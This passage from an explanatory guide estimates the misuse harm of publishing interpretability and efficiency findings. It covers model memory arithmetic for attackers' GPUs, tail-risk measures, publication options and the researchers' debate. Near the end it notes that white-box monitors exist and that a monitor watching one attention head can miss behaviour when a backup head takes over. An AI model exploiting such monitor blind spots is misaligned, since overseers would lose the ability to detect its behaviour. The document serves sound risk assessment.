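Reporting "0.07% to 51%" as the likely range would be misleading, because each end requires all six inputs to be extreme in the same direction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking experts for a most likely value and an interval for each input, then running a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The range is the middle 90% of the results.

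A shortcut gives a similar answer here. Suppose the low and high values mark a 90% interval for each input (treating *g*ᵉ − 1 as one input), the inputs are independent, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The widths of the intervals then combine like this:

**√((ln 8)² + (ln 7.1)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.6)²) ≈ 3.29**

The top of the result's 90% range is now about 27 times the bottom (*e*^3.29, where *e* is the mathematical constant), instead of 730 times. The range runs from about 0.4% to 10% of a year's harm. The median is 1.9%, and the largest values pull the mean up to 3.1%.

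The bell curves are only approximate, since they occasionally allow *a* and *b* to exceed 1. This may not matter much, because when Halstead and Righetti tried two kinds of curve for such inputs, the median results typically differed by less than 20%.

The assumption that the inputs are independent is more doubtful. Attackers short of computing power are the most likely adopters, so *a* and *b* probably rise together, and a larger saving attracts more users. If all the inputs moved together perfectly, the range would be 730-fold again. Murray and colleagues partly address this by drawing all the inputs for each run from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about one input can be pessimistic about the others too.

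### How many days the low case saves

If an actor can't yet afford a capability, the assumed *g* of 1.3 makes it affordable ln 1.3 ÷ ln *r* years sooner, where *r* is the factor by which its cost falls each year. If the cost falls threefold a year, that is 0.262 ÷ 1.099 ≈ 0.239 years, or about 87 days. If it falls tenfold a year, that is about 42 days.

These values of *r* come from measured prices. Tadepalli quotes a 90% interval for inference of 1.54 to 6.75 times a year, which gives a gain of 222 days at 1.54 and 50 days at 6.75. The lead time in the low case is half a year, so the gain there can't exceed about 182 days, however slowly costs fall.

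Suppose a group would do $100 million of harm a year once it had the capability, and could otherwise have afforded it in four months. If the cost falls threefold each year, getting it 87 days sooner adds about $24 million of harm, or $12 million after multiplying by *p*. The low case of the other formula gives only $70,000 for misuse that does $100 million of harm a year. The first figure is larger mainly because it is for a group that is certain to use the method and has no other obstacle. If only 2% of the potential harm came from such groups, as in the low case, the $12 million would fall to $240,000. This is still more than three times the $70,000, because reaching a capability early adds all of the harm it makes possible, instead of raising existing harm by 14%.

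### A model that almost fits

Memory limits can also have an all-or-nothing effect. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 35 GB at 4 bits, which is slightly more than a 32 GB graphics card can hold. If an interpretability finding lets engineers prune 10% of the weights without harming the model, the 4-bit version shrinks to 31.5 GB and fits on the card. This saving corresponds to a *g* of only 1.11, which would look unimportant in the formula for added harm.

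The attacker still has very little memory left. If the model has 80 layers, each with eight shared sets of 128-number keys and values, its KV cache takes about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits. The remaining 0.5 GB would hold about 1,500 tokens, and the software also needs some memory. Ordinary 3-bit quantization, which requires no new finding, reduces the weights to about 26 GB and leaves nearly 6 GB free.

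Real files are larger than this arithmetic suggests. llama.cpp lists Llama 3.1 70B in its common 4-bit format at 43.1 GB. For the 3-bit formats, the table uses the average bits per weight that llama.cpp lists for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Version of the 70-billion-parameter model | Weights | Left on a 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 4 bits | 35.0 GB | Does not fit |
| Exactly 4 bits, 10% pruned | 31.5 GB | 0.5 GB |
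| Exactly 3 bits | 26.3 GB | 5.7 GB |
| Common 4-bit format | 43.1 GB | Does not fit |
| Common 4-bit format, 10% pruned | 38.8 GB | Does not fit |
| Larger 3-bit format (3.66 bits) | 32.0 GB | None |
| Larger 3-bit format, 10% pruned | 28.8 GB | 3.2 GB |
| Smallest 3-bit format (3.25 bits) | 28.5 GB | 3.5 GB |

With real files, pruning 10% therefore lets the attacker use a somewhat better 3-bit file than before, but still not the common 4-bit version.

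#### How good the substitute is

Whether 3-bit quantization cancels the finding's effect depends on how much it reduces the model's quality. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) tested llama.cpp's formats on Llama 3.1 8B. The original model averaged 69.5 on five benchmarks, and three 3-bit versions averaged between 65.5 and 68.8. The loss was larger on school mathematics problems, where the score fell from 77.6 to 68.3 in the worst case.

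Compression seems to harm models that reason at length more than other models. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning? (2025)* found 4-bit weights nearly lossless for such models but classed 3-bit weights as risky, its label for a drop of at least 3%. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning (2026)* found that reasoning models stored in few bits also write more tokens. If a 3-bit model needs 30% more tokens to finish a task, it takes longer and fills more of the cache. In that study, 4-bit compression harmed larger models less than small ones, so a 70-billion-parameter model may lose less than Kurt's results suggest.

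Pruning can also be the better choice at the same size. Removing 25% of the weights and storing the rest in 4 bits takes as much memory as storing them all in 3 bits. *Semantic Retention and Extreme Compression in LLMs (2025)* found that the combination preserved about 20% more of the model's performance than 3-bit storage alone. But that combination is an existing technique, so it belongs in the baseline.

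The assumption that 10% of the weights can be removed without hurting performance is generous. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game (2026)* tested Llama-2-7B quantized to 4 bits. The model's perplexity on one test was 14.9 with three of its 32 layers removed and 18.6 with six removed.

Suppose 50 attackers own 32 GB cards, and each would do an extra $20,000 of harm a year with the 4-bit model. If they had no substitute, the finding would add $1 million of harm a year, which falls to $250,000 when *p* and *L* are both 0.5. The finding adds only $25,000 if the 3-bit version already lets them do 90% of that extra harm, but the full $250,000 if the 3-bit version fails at the task. Attackers with 24 GB cards gain nothing because even the pruned model is too large for them, and those with 48 GB cards gain nothing because they could already run the unpruned model.

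### Common errors

| Error | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using a headline saving as *g* | *g* equals the compression figure in a paper's abstract | Entering threefold cache compression as *g* = 3 makes the low case 5 times too high |
| Counting credit twice | The same doubt lowers two inputs | If *p* is already 0.5, halving *L* because "the method may not have needed interpretability" makes the answer half what it should be |
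| Using one *b* for all misuse | A single estimate covers fraud, hacking and surveillance | If *b* is 0.02 for 90% of the harm and 0.5 for the rest, the correct average is 0.07, but a simple average gives 0.26 |
| Hiding rare severe harms | The result is one average, with no probabilities | An average of $30 million a year may include a 1-in-200 chance of $4 billion |
| False precision | The result has many digits and no range | "0.0701%" when *b* is a guess |

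Using one *b* for all misuse assumes that computing power limits a phone scammer and a ransomware gang to the same extent. Analysts may be especially tempted to do this when they have a total for *h*. For example, applying the low case to all $500 billion of cybercrime gives $350 million.

Rare, severe harms need to be estimated separately because we can learn little about them from typical years. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the 2017 WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion of damage, but it contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours. They think worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya, another 2017 worm, could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts struggle to account for such extremes when estimating an average, and suggest modelling them separately.

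*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk (2025)* describes two measures familiar to insurers and banks. Value at Risk is the loss that a year has only a small chance, such as 1%, of exceeding. Expected Shortfall is the average loss in the years beyond that point. Suppose a simulation of 1,000 years produces $10 million of harm in 995 of them and $4 billion in the other five. The mean is $30 million and the 99% Value at Risk is $10 million, but the Expected Shortfall for the worst 1% of years is $2 billion. A finding that raised the number of catastrophic years from five to six would add $4 million to the mean and leave the Value at Risk unchanged.

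### Reporting the result

Murray and colleagues recommend stating results as the chance that yearly damage exceeds a given amount. For a kind of misuse that does $1 billion of harm a year, the calculation above could be reported like this:

The finding would add about $20 million of harm, with a 90% range of $4 million to $100 million and a 5% chance of more than $100 million. All the inputs are assumed, and the result depends most on *b*.

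Experts should expect a range this wide. In their model of computer worms, Halstead and Righetti report 90% intervals that span one to two orders of magnitude, and they advise readers to treat the results as order-of-magnitude guides.

Publishing the source of every input also helps, because a reader who disagrees with one number can change it and see whether it matters. Anterola and colleagues list their sources in a table for their model of cyber risk, which multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. Only the total harm has a firm outside source, and they describe their attack volumes and success probabilities as their own illustrative values.

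Asking experts directly for an estimate can catch mistakes that a range doesn't. Halstead and Righetti did this alongside their model, asking cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters how much damage worms would do in a year. They gave less weight to the answers for a world without further AI progress, because those were about ten times higher than past damage implied. For an efficiency finding, an analyst could ask people who study cybercrime, without showing them the formula, how much more harm a particular group would do if its computing bill fell by a quarter. If their answer is far from the calculated one, the values of *b* and *e* are the first to check.

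## Using the estimate to decide what to publish

When deciding what to publish, a team has to weigh the estimated added harm against how much its finding would help safety research and people who defend against misuse. The team can usually choose an option between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

### What each option changes

| Option | Effect on the estimate | Cost to safety research |
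|---|---|---|
| Publish in full, with fast code | None, since the formula for added harm already describes this case | None |
| Publish the explanation without the optimised method | Lowers *a*, because fewer people can build a method than install one, and shortens *L* by the time it takes someone to build it | Other researchers can't easily check the efficiency results |
| Share first with a trusted group | Shortens *L*, unless a member leaks the finding | Newcomers and outsiders wait |
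| Delay | Shortens *L* | Everyone outside the team waits |
| Choose another project | Removes all the harm that depended on the finding | Nobody learns what the project would have found |

None of these options changes *h*, *b* or *e*, which describe the attackers and their victims.

A delay shortens the expected lead time by less than its own length, because another team may publish the same result during the delay. Suppose the chance of rediscovery is the same every month and the average wait for it is 12 months. After a six-month delay, the expected lead time is 12 × exp(−6/12), or about 7.3 months, so the delay removes only 4.7 months.

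Choosing another project can also prevent less misuse than it seems to. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* points out that people who can do interpretability research can often do capabilities research too, and that academics will publish one or the other. If a researcher builds a faster cache instead, misuse may increase.

### The publication debate

In that post, Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case. They would first show a few trusted people any work with high potential to advance AI capabilities, and publish the rest widely. They list four channels in order of reach: a private document, a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a preprint and a conference paper. They consider foundational insights the riskiest because they can lead to new architectures. Methods that only detect something inside a model seem safer to them, and another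 example of a known kind of circuit carries very little risk.

They also expect a small number of publishing decisions to account for most of the impact, so five harmless publications don't show that a sixth, more important one will be harmless. Suppose 99 findings would each add $10,000 of harm and one would add $50 million. Withholding the 99 would prevent less than $1 million of harm and lose the benefits of 99 papers. A quick review of every finding is worthwhile if it has a reasonable chance of catching the $50 million finding.

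Nate Soares of MIRI goes further in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He wants researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance the capabilities frontier, and to share them within a network of people who promise not to use them that way. He accepts that this would slow research, and thinks it is much more important to stop publishing direct capabilities work. He also guesses that the field is not yet close to such findings and needs to grow, which secrecy would hinder. The case for secrecy depends on a prediction that interpretability will produce serious capability gains before it is good enough to make AI safe.

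Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who gave Hobbhahn and Chan a statement for their post, is "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis". He thinks it is worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. Trying to track indirect effects, such as someone later building on a fundamental insight, seems to him too difficult and paralysing to be worthwhile. He cares more about which projects people choose, since research that would do harm if published was probably the wrong research to do.

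Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, as Nanda, Smith and six colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Stephen Casper, another researcher quoted in the post, doubts that interpretability is the right category to single out, because any basic research on machine learning can produce risky insights and different kinds of interpretability carry very different risks. He adds that many techniques for making a network more interpretable make it perform worse, which is a reason to publish them. The history of compression methods supports his doubt about the category, since a rule for interpretability papers would have missed LLM.int8(), which came from efficiency researchers.

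The disagreement between Soares and Nanda depends partly on how much secrecy harms interpretability research. A commenter on Soares's post argues that people underestimate this harm if they imagine one big insight solving interpretability. If progress instead comes from software tools, the commenter says, it needs thousands of users who complain, fix bugs and add features. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for a world where everyone can easily inspect their models.

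In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes working under restricted sharing on METR's report about the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. METR had to justify each question in advance, so it couldn't ask open-ended ones that might have revealed unexpected problems. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When they could talk to more of their peers, considerations came up that the small group had missed. A trusted group reviewing an interpretability finding could miss things for the same reason.

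Cotra was discussing the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 while making all AI research public. Cotra likes the idea but says it would be very hard to achieve, because it would eliminate valuable trade secrets. The plan would also give people who misuse open-weight models every new efficiency method as soon as anyone discovered it.

### When the worry is malicious actors

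Most of these arguments are about AI companies building more powerful systems too quickly. The companies' engineers can turn an explanation alone into a new architecture, so withholding the code hardly slows them down. Most fraudsters need working code, so for misuse the code is usually riskier than the explanation, the opposite of Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking.

A team worried about criminals can also share its finding with a wider trusted group than Soares's network. That network has to exclude anyone who would use a finding to advance frontier AI, which rules out many employees of AI companies, but the team can include those employees.

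Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that the more useful an interpretability tool is for safety, the more useful it is for capabilities. One of the people they consulted, named only as Lucius, expects that any understanding deep enough to align a network would also be enough to improve it greatly. If so, researchers can't get the safety benefit without the danger. Safety benefits are less closely tied to misuse through efficiency, because a team can often explain what a group of attention heads does without releasing software that exploits it.

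Someone who fears rapid AI progress may count ordinary users' savings as part of the harm, because cheaper AI for millions of businesses brings in money for building stronger models. If the only worry is misuse, those savings are a benefit to weigh against what criminals gain.

### Do defenders gain more?

Hobbhahn had argued in *The Defender’s Advantage of Interpretability* (2022) that interpretability usually helps alignment more than capabilities. The comparison comes from biosecurity, where making a virus deadlier in order to study it helps attackers, while a vaccine against a whole family of viruses mainly helps defenders. Hobbhahn gives several reasons to put interpretability in the second group:

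- A safety researcher who discovers something dangerous inside a model can act on it immediately, while a capabilities researcher still has to develop an improvement.
- The tools work on existing models, so nobody has to build a more dangerous one to test them.
- Researchers can use the tools during training, before anyone deploys the model.
- Alignment probably requires a detailed understanding of the model, while capabilities can improve through trial and error.

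Hobbhahn expects general methods to have a clearer advantage than a detailed account of one phenomenon, which may have almost none. The advantage can also disappear if researchers learn enough to improve a system without learning why it got better. Experts disagree about particular studies. Hobbhahn thought Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data, had some chance of improving capabilities. Nanda replied that this kind of work was the least concerning, because it used toy models far from the frontier. Both thought it was right to publish it.

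The argument applies only partly to malicious actors. Its "defender" is someone trying to stop a model from deceiving people, but a fraudster's model may be doing what the fraudster asks. The argument's first reason still applies, because attackers also need someone to turn the finding into a method. A team that publishes optimised code does that work for them and gives up most of the advantage.

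Cheaper inference helps defenders in a different way, by letting them check more messages or scan more code. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, whether published research helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible. Suppose a platform can afford to check 40% of its messages, and a new method lets both the platform and scammers get 20% more computing for the same money. The scammers send 20% more messages. Honest users write nearly all the traffic and send no more than before, so the platform can now check 48%. If its filter catches every scam it checks, then for every 100 scams sent before the change, the number getting through rises from 60 to 62.4. If the platform could originally check 60% of messages, the number would instead fall from 40 to 33.6.

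Under these assumptions, the platform comes out ahead if:

**share checked × share caught > 1 ÷ (1 + *g*)**

With a *g* of 1.2, the threshold is about 45%. The rule stops working when the platform already checks nearly everything, because the platform then has to use the saving to improve its filter. The example also overstates how much the saving helps text scammers, since computing power rarely limits them. If they send no more messages than before, the platform gains at any starting share below 100%.

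AI companies can use the same savings to monitor their customers, and interpretability gives them another way to monitor. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now concentrates on research likely to help safety within about 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Their written reasoning is therefore less useful to monitors. White-box monitors inspect the model's internal activity instead. Anthropic already runs monitors built on interpretability research, although Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

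These monitors can't reach attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, and these attackers gain most directly from efficiency research. The useful defences against them are at the target, such as spam filters and software that finds flaws before an intruder does.

### A decision about redundant attention heads

A safety team might discover that attention heads often seem redundant because some of them are backups, which take over only when another head fails or when the text is unusual. This matters for safety because a monitor that watches one head may miss a behaviour when that head's backup takes over.

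The finding also suggests a way to save memory. The method in *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* already halves the KV cache by exploiting redundant heads, but it makes the model less accurate. The team works out which backup heads need their own cache entries and halves the cache with almost no loss of accuracy.

The actors most likely to benefit are hacking gangs that run open-weight models themselves. Consider a gang that gives Qwen3 8B 32,768 tokens of stolen code, with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache. Halving the cache reduces the memory it needs from 6.0 to 4.8 GiB, a *g* of about 1.23. Reconstructing the entries takes some time, so the team uses 1.2. It assumes that these gangs do $200 million of harm a year and would use any saving to attack more targets, so *e* is 1. It sets *a* and *b* at 0.3, *p* at 0.5 and *L* at one year. Publishing everything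 would then add:

**0.3 × 0.3 × $200 million × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = $1.8 million**

For the other options, the team assumes that an outside engineer would need four months to build the method from the explanation. It also assumes a one-in-three chance that nobody would bother, which lowers the expected *a* to 0.2. If the team shares the finding with a trusted group, it estimates a 20% chance of an immediate leak.

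| Option | Share who adopt (*a*) | Expected lead time | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | 0.3 | 12 months | $1.8 million |
| Share with a trusted group for six months, then publish in full | 0.3 | 7.3 months, or 12 if it leaks | $1.2 million |
| Delay for six months, then publish in full | 0.3 | 7.3 months | $1.1 million |
| Publish only the explanation | 0.2 | 8.6 months | $0.9 million |
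| Never publish | 0 | None | $0 |

All the inputs are guesses, but errors in *h*, *b*, *g*, *e* and *p* change every row by the same proportion, so they don't affect the ranking. Publishing only the explanation adds less harm than either six-month wait and gives safety researchers the explanation immediately, so the team can rule out both waits. It can also rule out never publishing if it thinks fixing other people's monitors is worth more than $0.9 million.

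The team still has to decide whether to release the code. Suppose legitimate users, including companies that filter messages or scan their own software, spend $5 billion a year on this kind of inference. If they adopt the method at the same rate as the gangs, full publication saves them about $125 million after we multiply by *p* and *L*, while publishing only the explanation saves them about $60 million. Releasing the code therefore adds $65 million of savings and $0.9 million of harm. A team whose only concern about releasing the code is misuse should release it, even if it thinks a dollar lost to crime matters ten times as much as a dollar saved on computing.

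A team that shares Soares's fear of rapid AI progress might count much of that $65 million as harm and keep the code private. But Soares's rule covers only findings that could *significantly* advance the frontier. If inference costs fall threefold a year, ordinary progress produces a 1.2-fold saving in about two months, so the rule probably doesn't cover this finding.

A small chance of disaster could still reverse the decision. If releasing the code had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $64 billion of damage, the expected loss would cancel the gain. It seems very unlikely that a saving of a sixth would create a risk that high, unless the smaller cache lets a dangerous model fit on hardware that couldn't hold it before. The team should check for that before releasing the code.
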